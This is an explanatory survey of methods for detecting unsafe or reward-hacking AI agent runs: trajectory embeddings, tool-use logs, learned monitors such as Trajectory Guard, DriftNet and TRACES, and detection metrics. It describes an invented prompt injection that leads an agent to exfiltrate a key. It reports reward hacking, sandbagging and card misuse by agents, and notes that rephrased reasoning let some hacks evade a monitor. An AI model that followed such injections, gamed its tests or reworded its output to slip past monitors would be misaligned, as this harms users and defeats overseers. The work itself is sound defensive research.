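# Representing the runs of AI agents for safety analysis: embeddings, tool-use graphs and attack graphs

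## What does the record of an agent's run contain?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by reading files, searching the web, running code or sending email. Each run leaves a record of messages, actions and results, which engineers call a trajectory, trace, transcript or log. Safety analysts use these records to find out whether an agent did harm, how it happened, and whether a warning could have come sooner. The raw text is hard to use this way because it is long and strictly chronological, so researchers convert it into forms that a computer can compare, search or reason about.

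An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, an action or a whole run, computed so that similar items get similar numbers. A tool-use graph links the steps of one run, often together with the files and services the agent accessed. An attack graph is based on the system rather than on any observed run, and maps the conditions and actions by which someone could bring that system to a harmful state.

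### The agent loop

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools, and a loop that connects them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which contains the name of an outside function and its arguments, such as a command to print a file. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message without a tool call. According to Bolin, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

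The model outputs text, and the harness acts on that text, for example by opening a file. Every tool call and every result therefore passes through the harness, which makes a detailed record possible.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, write such a run as

τ = (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where u is the user's request, a_t is the agent's action at step t, o_t is the result that came back, and T is the number of steps. A step is one action together with its result. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a reference page from an open project that sets logging standards for software, contains about the smallest possible example. The user asks for the weather in Paris (u), the agent calls a weather function with "Paris" as its argument (a₁), and the function returns rain and 57°F (o₁).

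Li and colleagues label each whole trajectory safe or unsafe. Ma and colleagues do the same, reasoning that a human operator often notices that a session ended badly without knowing which action was at fault. Such labels take little effort to produce, but they give a detector trained on them no direct information about where in the run the problem occurred.

### What logs leave out

A full log records the order of the steps and each tool's name, arguments and results. Some logs also contain written reasoning. Bolin shows that a reasoning entry in Codex consists of a short readable summary and an encrypted block, so an outside analyst has only the summary. Even complete reasoning would need careful interpretation. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a reasoning trace is something the model emitted, not an observation of the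 computation behind its output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions.

Many logs are incomplete. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in "Development" status in April 2026, recommend that software record the name of each tool. They make arguments and results optional, and by default they leave out the messages to and from the model, because this content is often large and sensitive. These are good reasons, but the resulting logs lack most of the evidence a safety analyst needs.

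A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the earlier entries with a shorter list. The model's input at step 200 may therefore differ from the 199 steps before it. An analyst may also have to trust that whoever holds the log has not edited it, because Wang and colleagues found that the published descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed report no protection against tampering.

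*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) observes that traces record which agent acted and the order of events, but never what a step relied on. This is the most important omission, and it affects even the best logs. Logs commonly give each tool call an identifier and repeat it on the result, which links the call to its own output but not to any later call that used that output. The order of events is not a reliable guide to these links, because, as *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) notes, a call may reuse something from many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Analysts therefore have to reconstruct the links, for instance by finding a file name from one result in the arguments of a later call.

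### An invented run and its twin

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise the supplier invoices in a folder and email the summary to finance. One invoice contains a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent may follow as if its user had given them. The injection mentions an address outside the company and a file called .env, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. A second invented run is harmless but uses the same tools in the same order.

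| Step | Tool | Invented run | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List folder | The invoice folder | The invoice folder |
| 2 | Read file | An invoice whose last lines hide an instruction naming .env and an outside address | An invoice that names a reply template and a colleague |
| 3 | Read file | .env, which holds a key | The reply template |
| 4 | Send email | The summary, to finance | The summary, to finance |
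| 5 | Send email | The key, to the outside address | The filled template, to the colleague |

A log that contains only tool names is identical for both runs: list, read, read, send, send. Adding the arguments shows that the runs differ in which file the agent opened at step 3 and in what it sent and to whom at step 5. The results connect these differences to the invoice, but each run's invoice supplied both the file name and the recipient. "The agent acted on something it read in a document" is therefore true of both runs, as it is of most useful office work.

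The theft is also hard to identify from any single step. Agents that set up software have ordinary reasons to open .env, and this agent needs email for its job. Step 5 is the most suspicious by itself, but only to a reader who recognises the string in the email as a key, which is easiest after seeing step 3. Ma and colleagues note that reading credentials is benign and calling an outside service is routine, but that doing one after the other may amount to a leak. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), whose safety monitor *NEXUS* checks an agent's planned tool calls before they run, describe a similar case in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends its contents elsewhere, with each step reasonable on its own.

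### Too many runs to read

Someone reading the whole invented run carefully would catch the theft in a minute. Real runs are much longer. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). There are also many of them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and published logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. That is about 115,000 tokens per run, although some of these may be the same conversation resent with each new call. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models and 13 scaffolds, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

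Language models can do part of the reading. With their help, Kapoor and Stroebl found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards while booking flights. A success rate would have revealed neither. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the firm Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout for the same purpose. It runs "scanners" on thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each scanner is a function that looks for one thing, such as a refusal or a sign that the model has detected that it is being tested. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises analysts to read some transcripts by hand, then define the signal they want, and check a sample of the scanner's output against known answers. It adds that some patterns are statistical and are not apparent in any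 single transcript.

So scanners solve much of the problem of volume, but someone must first decide what to scan for. Scanners also don't show how to compare whole runs, or how to trace the key in step 5 back to the invoice in step 2.

### Error, misbehaviour and manipulation

Runs go wrong for different reasons, and a method that catches one sort of failure may be useless against another.

An honest error is a failed attempt at the intended task. The *AgentRx* (2026) checklist for diagnosing such failures includes skipped steps, invented information and misread tool output. In Zhao's example, a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it in the right order, but the run fails because the price is out of date by the time the agent confirms.

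An agent misbehaves on its own when it departs from what its user or developer wanted without an outsider steering it. The best-known form is reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task, for example by looking up a benchmark's answers. An agent's own misbehaviour is hard to distinguish from honest error. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has separate categories for agents that reason wrongly about what they may do and agents that bypass or disable a security control to proceed. A log often fits either category, because the difference depends partly on what the agent was "trying" to do, and a log contains no direct evidence of that.

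The prompt injection in the invented run is a form of manipulation by an outsider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classes it as a failure that comes from the agent's environment. The paper's taxonomy also lists well-meaning operators who misconfigure an agent or give it too much access as a source of failure. The agent in the invented run had too much access as well. It didn't need to read .env to summarise invoices, and a tighter permission would have stopped the theft whatever the invoice contained.

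An analyst can make these distinctions only if the log kept the relevant data. Suppose it contains the arguments of every call but none of the results. The analyst then sees the agent open .env and mail something to a stranger for no visible reason. This looks like the agent's own misbehaviour because the log omits the text of the invoice, which contained the evidence of manipulation.

### How to score a detector

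Most detectors give each run a score and flag those that score above a threshold. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 runs, of which 20 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags: 16/20 = 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags: 49/980 = 0.05.
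- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really bad: 16/65 ≈ 0.25.
- F1 combines precision and recall, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes to about 0.38 here. It is high only when both are high.

Three out of four alarms are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because good runs are so much more common than bad ones. If half of the 1,000 runs were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.94. A detector can therefore look much better on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs than it would in daily use. Accuracy, the share of runs that the detector gets right, is an even worse guide. It is 94.7% in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

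Recall alone is just as easy to inflate. When Li and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to judge the runs in a safety benchmark called ATBench, it reached 100% recall, 49.5% accuracy and an F1 of 66.2%. These figures are consistent with the model calling every run unsafe.

Unlike all of these measures, AUROC (written ROC-AUC in some papers) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad run above a random good one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The 20 bad and 980 good runs form 19,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means the detector ordered the equivalent of 17,640 of them correctly. An operator can't work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect on a given day.

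The choice of good runs matters as much as the choice of measure. Hossain and colleagues report an F1 of 0.949 for NEXUS on their own synthetic test set, but only 0.591 on AgentHarm, a benchmark where harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts often use the same tools. They conclude that the plan of tool calls carries no sign of harmful intent in such cases. The invented run and its twin are a milder case because their arguments differ, but a detector that used only the sequence of tools would still give both the same score.

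## Can a vector summary of a run reveal misbehaviour?

The invented run and its twin use the same tools in the same order, so a summary must use the text of the steps to tell them apart. A vector summary turns the text of the whole run into one list of numbers. Runs of five steps and five hundred steps then have the same format, so a program can compare any two with simple arithmetic. The risk is that one bad step among many ordinary ones changes the numbers too little to be noticed.

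### From text to vector

The analyst first chooses the unit to embed. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) writes each step as a single string containing the tool's name, the agent's stated thought, the arguments and the result. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) embeds each action and each result separately and leaves out the agent's reasoning.

Next, a text encoder converts each string into a vector. The encoder is a neural network that analysts usually take ready-made and leave unchanged. DriftNet's encoder outputs 768 numbers per step, and the one that Gill and colleagues use outputs 3,072. Analysts usually measure how close two vectors are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

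The last operation is pooling. In its simplest form, the analyst averages the step vectors e₁ to e_T, number by number:

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

A detector then scores v, for example by measuring how far it lies from the average of known good runs.

### How averaging hides a bad step

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with a vector of length 1. Nineteen point in the same direction n, which stands for normal work, and one points in a direction b at right angles to it. The average is (19n + b)/20, and its cosine similarity with n is

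19 / √(19² + 1²) = 19 / √362 ≈ 0.999

The bad step has a similarity of 0 with normal work, yet it turns the average by only about three degrees.

Good runs don't all point exactly along n, so a three-degree difference can be hard to detect. Suppose ordinary steps vary along b with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of each other. The bad step alone is then ten standard deviations from normal. Averaging T steps reduces its contribution to 1/T but reduces the standard deviation only to 0.1/√T, so the bad step shifts the average by 10/√T standard deviations. That is about 2.2 for a run of 20 steps and 1 for a run of 100, which is no larger than the ordinary differences between good runs.

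Averaging also discards the order of the steps. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), which proposes a way to choose tests for programming agents, keeps a little more information about each run. It joins the mean and standard deviation of the step vectors to the vectors of the first, middle and last steps, which gives 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers. In the invented run, those are steps 1, 3 and 5, which happen to include the opening of .env and the email with the key. In a run of 200 steps, the method would keep only three individual step vectors, and the other 197 would contribute only to the mean and standard deviation.

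Another remedy is to score every step and keep the highest score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this with the internal states of a language model. It uses the highest token score instead of a weighted average, so that a long input doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. But each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 1% per step, a harmless run of 20 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The highest score also helps only when some step looks bad by itself, and opening .env and sending an email are both ordinary actions.

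### Averages with and without labels

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested averaged vectors on agents' plans, which were lists of commands or tool calls without the results. GPT-5 made bad versions by inserting one to three steps that didn't belong, such as closing the music app halfway through a search for new releases. Three standard anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag whatever differs, reached F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53.

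These are poor results. The test set had 836 bad plans and 1,000 good ones, so flagging every plan would have given an F1 of about 0.63. The two weaker detectors had precisions of 0.45 and 0.43, and flagging plans at random would have achieved roughly the same, since its precision would match the share of bad plans in the set.

Averaging probably explains part of this result, as Advani argues, because it dilutes the signal. But these detectors also had no bad plans to learn from. Gill and colleagues used labelled runs and got a very different result. They ran three models 50 times per task on benchmarks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept the tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A standard classifier trained on the averaged vectors of about 33 labelled runs of a task could tell successes from failures among the other runs of that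 task, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.93.

An average can retain a good deal of information about a run. Comparing runs of the same task removes much of the ordinary variation that would otherwise hide signs of failure, and a failing run has probably gone wrong over several steps rather than one.

Gill and colleagues' method may not catch misbehaviour, because it predicts whether the benchmark's checker accepted the run, and a checker also accepts a reward hack that works. The method needs labelled successes and failures of the same task, which someone monitoring an office assistant would rarely have. Gill and colleagues also built a more elaborate model, Precog-RM, to learn from many tasks at once. It carried over to new tasks within a benchmark but not to new benchmarks. In one test on unfamiliar benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.69, while the same network with random weights reached 0.74.

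### Trajectory Guard

Advani's own detector keeps the order of the steps. Its recurrent encoder, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), processes one step vector at a time and updates a memory of 128 numbers after each. The final memory summarises the plan. A separate small network turns the user's task into another 128 numbers, so the detector can measure the distance between task and plan.

Advani trained both parts on 5,752 good plans, with the loss

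L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive term concerns whether the plan fits the task. It is max(0, d(own) − d(other) + 1), where d(own) is the distance from the task to its own plan and d(other) is the distance to a plan for some other task. It is zero when the other plan is at least 1 further away than the task's own plan. The reconstruction term concerns whether the sequence is well formed. It is the mean squared error when a decoder rebuilds the original step vectors from the 128 numbers. A network trained only on good plans should rebuild strange sequences less accurately than familiar ones.

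Both terms contribute. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive term alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both. On the test set Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on the command lists and 0.94 on the tool calls. Advani compared it with language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to assess a plan:

| Detector | F1, both kinds of plan | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
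| Isolation Forest on averaged vectors | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.92 | 735 ms |

The best judge is still more accurate than Trajectory Guard, and Gemini Flash 1.5 was an old model by 2026. Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed. It takes 32 ms on a modest graphics processor, while the judges' times are for API calls.

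The inserted steps also make most bad plans longer than the good ones they came from, and the comparison doesn't include a detector that only counts steps. Trajectory Guard's F1 falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, and eleven steps is short for an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed size of the memory, because the decoder rebuilds long plans badly even when they are good, which raises false alarms.

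Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It caught 86% of the 3,802 security failures in one and 92% of the 184 multi-agent system failures in the other. Both collections contain only bad runs, so these figures don't measure its false alarm rate.

### Averaging after the steps have met

The GRU compresses the run into its memory one step at a time. The alternative in DriftNet keeps one vector per step, passes them all through a transformer, a network that revises each vector using a weighted mix of the others, and then averages the results. After the revision, the vector for step 5 of the invented run can reflect that step 3 read a key, and the vectors of neighbouring steps can change as well, so the bad step can affect several of the twenty vectors being averaged.

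Gill and colleagues measured how much this matters for predicting success. Precog-RM also averages after a transformer, and removing the transformer cut its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.80. Adding each step's position also lowered it, to 0.81. On their data, knowing what else happened in the run seems to have been more useful than knowing exactly when each step happened.

DriftNet does use position, and it also compares each step's arguments with the user's contact list to add four facts about the step, such as whether an email address is external. These facts would distinguish the invented run from its twin, provided the colleague is in the contacts. An encoder alone may not distinguish them, because two emails that differ mainly in the address can have very similar embeddings.

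Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic runs, split so that no task appeared in both the training and test sets. DriftNet detected successful prompt injections with an F1 of 0.983. A simple classifier based on counts, such as the number of external recipients and suspicious keywords, had an F1 of 0.678 on the same runs. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent noticed an injection and ignored it, but it flagged 2.9% of the harmless runs designed to look suspicious.

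The data make the task easier than it would be in practice. A single language model wrote all the runs, none has more than 11 steps, and a lookup based on the fictional user and company in each run classifies 86% of runs correctly. The text embeddings can include those identities, though the four added facts don't. DriftNet clearly beats 86%, so this shortcut can't explain all of its accuracy, but nobody has shown how well it would work on a real company's logs.

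### A cheap detector of reward hacking

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides reward-hacking runs by real agents on 331 command-line tasks that agents can pass by cheating. The researchers told three frontier models to look for ways past the automated tests, and recorded 3,632 hacks. The most common kind was a program that passes the tests without containing any real logic. The dataset also includes 2,352 honest solutions by agents that were not given this instruction.

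In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small transformer encoder on these runs. It has 14 million parameters and took 15 hours to train on a laptop. The encoder takes the text of a run as tokens, averages the resulting vectors and outputs a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1.

The training makes distances on the sphere follow differences between outcomes. Each run τ has three labels, written R: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack and whether the agent had instructions to hack. For every pair of runs i and j in a batch, the loss is

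( ‖f(τᵢ) − f(τⱼ)‖ − (2/3) × the number of labels on which Rᵢ and Rⱼ differ )²

where f(τ) is the run's embedding. Two runs with the same labels should coincide, and two that differ on all three should sit at opposite ends of the sphere, a distance of 2 apart. The data contain four combinations:

| Kind of run | Rewarded | Hack | Told to hack | Target distance from a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
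| Told to hack, solved the task properly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Told to hack, earned nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Never told, solved the task properly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

After finishing the encoder, Belenky and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the 128 numbers into a probability that the run is a hack. On 690 runs of tasks not used in training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

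For comparison, GPT-5.4 working as a judge reached an AUROC of 0.951 and caught 71% of the hacks. But the judge's figures cover only 442 of the 690 runs, because they exclude runs where the agent was instructed to hack but the result didn't count as a hack. On the same 442 runs, the probe reached 0.965 and caught 91%. So the small encoder did better than the judge, which had only a prompt, at least on data like those the encoder was trained on.

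### Could the detector be cheating?

A trained detector can rely on accidental patterns in its data, and Belenky and colleagues checked for several. The original hack runs contain the instruction to hack, and a word-counting classifier that used only the first two actions got an AUROC of about 0.97. Belenky and colleagues therefore used versions in which Bercovich and colleagues had removed the instruction and had a language model rewrite the agent's messages to cut explicit references to hacking. Some references survived, such as an agent calling itself an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Belenky and colleagues searched for these with fixed patterns and a language model, and dropped 1,246 of the 3,632 hacks. They also made sure that no task appeared in both the training and test sets, and found that changing the markers that separate commands from messages barely affected the score.

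In the 442-run comparison, every hack came from an agent told to hack, and no honest run did. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising agents that had been told to hack, without recognising hacking itself, and "told to hack" is one of the labels the encoder was trained on. The result on all 690 runs is better evidence because it includes 248 runs in which the agent was told to hack but the run wasn't counted as a hack. Those labels are slightly doubtful, though, because a run that earned nothing may be a failed attempt to cheat.

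The rewriting is a bigger worry. As the two papers describe the data, a language model rewrote the messages in the hacks but not those in the honest runs, so an encoder could learn to recognise the rewriter's style. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid the same problem in MALT, its collection of 10,919 agent runs, by passing the reasoning from all runs through the same editing process. Belenky and colleagues report no such control.

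### Dependence on written reasoning

Removing the agent's messages gives some idea of how much the detector depends on them. The last row of this table comes from Bercovich and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 as the judge on a larger set of runs.

| Detector | Agent's messages | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | Included | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same encoder | Removed at test time | 0.621 | 9% |
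| Encoder retrained from scratch | Removed throughout | 0.763 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Removed from the hacks | 0.917 | 44% |

The score fell to 0.62 partly because the encoder had not been trained on runs without messages. After retraining on such runs it scored 0.76, which is a better estimate of what a network of this size can extract from commands and their output. The retrained encoder responded to commands that search for the tests or print them, but it missed hacks whose commands mostly just listed and read files. Combining it with the full encoder would have caught only 7 more of 167 hacks and raised 43 more false alarms.

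The judge's score suggests that the commands contain more evidence than the small encoder captures. That comparison is also confounded, because the honest runs have exactly the same average score in all of the judge's conditions, which implies that only the hacks had their messages removed.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how much reasoning matters. METR found that access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to judges looking for reward hacking, since a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands. Reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose and may leave no trace in its output. Gill and colleagues found that adding reasoning to actions and results did not improve predictions of success, although they could check this for only one model on one benchmark. The small encoder may therefore depend heavily on reasoning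 because of its size or the rewritten messages, not because of the nature of reward hacking.

Whatever the cause, this is a weakness, because an agent can change the text it writes. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rephrase the messages of 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language without changing the commands, and seven of the 30 then escaped detection. In a short artificial sequence designed to look clean, swapping one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877.

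Some misbehaviour may not appear in the record at all. In a test reported by *BenchShield* (2026), a language model labelled 40 runs from the transcript alone and was right only 36% of the time. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that a transcript shows what the agent attempted, while the grader's source code and the outcome record are needed to tell whether the attempt affected the score. Omissions are also hard to detect because, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out, a run in which the agent left something out consists of ordinary text and tool use, so it has no unusual step even before the steps are averaged into a vector.

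### Deleting one action at a time

A score for a whole run doesn't show an analyst where to look. Belenky and colleagues recover some of this by deleting each action in turn and recomputing the score:

Δᵢ = w · f(τ) − w · f(τ without action i)

Here w is the direction on the sphere that the probe associates with hacking. A large positive Δᵢ means that action i pushed the run towards "hack". In hacks, about 54% of the total effect fell in the first fifth of the run, where agents typically inspected the tests before exploiting them. Part of this early concentration may be an artefact, because the encoder accepts at most 4,096 tokens and a typical run is around 10,000, according to the paper.

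Belenky and colleagues then removed the most influential action from each run and scored the runs again. The share of hacks the probe caught at 5% false positives fell from 91% to 64%, so the probe does rely on the removed actions. The judge's share fell from 71% to 60%, and they conclude that the two detectors respond to the same signal. The evidence for that is thin, because the judge's AUROC was 0.939 after the targeted deletion and 0.943 after a random one, and the two were equal with five deletions. A difference this small could easily be chance in 442 runs.

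Deleting one step at a time also misleads when steps matter in combination. Suppose a detector flags the invented run if it contains either the reading of .env or the email with the key. Deleting one leaves the other, so the score doesn't change and both steps appear irrelevant. If the detector requires both steps, deleting either one removes the whole score, so each gets full credit. Δᵢ doesn't measure why the agent acted as it did in either case, so the invoice that started the theft could have a Δᵢ of zero.

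### From test scores to alarms

Suppose an operator applies the detector to 100,000 runs, of which 100 are hacks. It catches 83 of the hacks but also flags 5% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 61 is real. That share would be much higher where hacking is common. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents hacked in 57.1% of runs.

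| Per 100,000 runs | 100 hacks | 57,100 hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught (83%) | 83 | 47,393 |
| False alarms (5%) | 4,995 | 2,145 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.6% | 96% |

An operator therefore needs an estimate of how common hacking is, and test collections don't supply one. METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT isn't a meaningful base rate, because of how its staff selected the runs.

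For half of the alarms to be real in the first case, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08% with no loss of recall. The test by Belenky and colleagues can't show whether their detector could do this, because it has only 467 runs that aren't hacks, and a single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.2%. METR's best judges caught 80–90% of bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate, and METR likewise sees considerable room for improvement where reviewers can tolerate very few false alarms. Judges, too, do worse on longer runs. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use runs, one of them MALT, than on the other sources.

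A cheap detector could still be useful as a filter. Belenky and colleagues estimate that a judge costs about one US cent per run and their encoder a ten-thousandth of a cent, though they did not measure these costs. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat because it uses a list price for the judge but only the cost of electricity for the encoder. Judging all 100,000 runs would cost about $1,000, and judging only the 5,078 runs flagged by the encoder about $51. If the judge caught 71% of the hacks among the flagged runs, wrongly flagged 5% of the others and made its mistakes independently of the encoder, the operator would end up with 59 real alarms and 250 false ones. People could review that many alarms, but 41 hacks would be missed. If the two detectors respond to the same signal, as Belenky and colleagues believe, they will tend to be wrong about the same runs, and the judge will clear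 fewer of the false alarms.

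## Can a second model's internal states warn before the run ends?

In the invented run, a detector that needs the complete record raises its alarm only after the key has left the company. A useful warning has to come from a partial record, before the run ends. TRACES, the detector by Li and colleagues, is designed to produce one from the internal states of a second language model.

### Hidden states

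Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. A hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The state at the end of the third action in the invented run can therefore reflect the request, the invoice and the name .env, while an embedding of that step alone reflects only the step's own text.

An agent's own hidden states come from the computation that produced its actions, so they may contain information that the agent never wrote down. Extracting them requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't provide. Analysts can instead run the text of the agent's run through a second model, called an observer, and record the observer's hidden states. The runs in *ATBench* (2026), for example, came from the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B, and Li and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen3-4B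 and Llama-3.1-8B as observers. But an observer sees only the text, so its states will not reflect an intention that left no trace there.

A second model's hidden states may contain information about a run's safety that the model omits when asked whether the run is safe. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, built pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final action. In the unsafe run of each pair, the description of the tool that the agent called lacked some information. Three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at giving the unsafe run the higher score. But a score computed from a single direction in the guards' hidden states ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy dropped to near chance when the missing information concerned a tool the agent never called, so a shorter description alone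 didn't explain the result.

### How TRACES scores a partial run

After each step t, TRACES estimates

q_t = P(the whole run is unsafe | steps 1 to t)

The observer's weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues take its hidden state h_t at the end of the agent's t-th action, from a late layer, and a small encoder compresses it to a vector z_t of 256 numbers. TRACES then compares z_t with a bank of eight recurring patterns that it learned from the training runs. Pattern k has a centre c_k, which stands for a typical step of that kind, and a local subspace U_k, which consists of eight directions in which such steps vary. The match between step t and pattern k is

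s_{t,k} = α × cos(z_t, c_k) + β × ‖U_kᵀ(z_t − c_k)‖

The first term measures how closely the step points towards the centre, and the second measures how much of the step's difference from the centre lies along the pattern's directions.

The full description of the step, x_t, consists of a compressed copy of h_t, the vector z_t, the eight match scores and the same scores rescaled to sum to 1. TRACES appends the change since the previous step, x_t − x_{t−1}, because a sudden move from invoices to credentials may be more informative than either step alone. As in Trajectory Guard, a GRU summarises the steps so far, and a final layer converts the summary into q_t. TRACES raises an alarm when q_t passes a threshold chosen on validation data.

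For the invented run and its twin, a good detector might produce scores like these (the numbers are made up):

| Step | Action in the invented run | q_t | q_t in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Read the invoice | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Read .env | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Email the summary | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Email the key | 0.96 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm comes two steps before the theft. It can't come at step 2, because TRACES records the state at the end of the action, before the text of the invoice comes back. The injection can't affect the score until the agent's next action.

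### Training without step labels

The training data have one label per run. Copying "unsafe" to every step of an unsafe run would teach the detector that listing a folder is dangerous, so Li and colleagues use a loss with three parts:

- The final score q_T should match the run's label.
- In safe runs, every score should be low. In unsafe runs, the scores should be high, but early steps get little weight and later steps get more.
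- In unsafe runs, a later step should score higher than an earlier one by at least a set margin.

The parts have weights of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.05. Li and colleagues also tried the cruder method of copying the label to every step. That version raised an early alarm in 86.9% of the unsafe ATBench runs, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were on unsafe runs, which make up about half of the total.

### Two measures of early warning

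The early detection rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the detector raises an alarm before the last step. It doesn't count alarms on safe runs, so a detector that always raised an alarm at step 1 would score 100%. The rate also counts an alarm on the second-to-last step the same as one on the first.

The area under the prefix curve doesn't depend on a threshold. Li and colleagues cut every run at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps, compute the AUROC at each cut from the scores so far, and average the four values. In the invented pair, the cuts fall at steps 1 to 4. The two runs tie at the first two cuts (AUROC 0.5) and are in the right order at the last two (AUROC 1), so the area is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, or 75 on their percentage scale.

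Their results on ATBench, a set of labelled synthetic runs, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Detector | Recall on full runs | Accuracy on full runs | Early detection rate | Area under prefix curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 100.0 | 49.5 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 80.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| AgentDoG, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 82.5 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| TRACES, Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 85.5 | 41.4 | 77.9 |
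| TRACES, Qwen3-4B | 93.9 | 83.0 | 47.5 | 82.2 |

The Qwen3-4B judge has a higher early detection rate than either version of TRACES, but it seems to call every complete run unsafe, and its early scores are no better than chance (an area of 50). The same small model is far more useful as an observer, when TRACES reads its internal states, although TRACES learned from labelled runs and the judge had only a prompt. The best baseline on the prefix curve is AgentDoG, a guard model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on whole-run labels, and it trails TRACES by 19 points.

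TRACES also leads on the prefix curve in the three settings of ASSEBench, another collection of labelled agent runs. Its best areas under the curve are 80.3, 77.0 and 96.9, compared with 67.3, 67.4 and 79.3 for the best baselines. It has higher early detection rates than every baseline except the Qwen3-4B judge.

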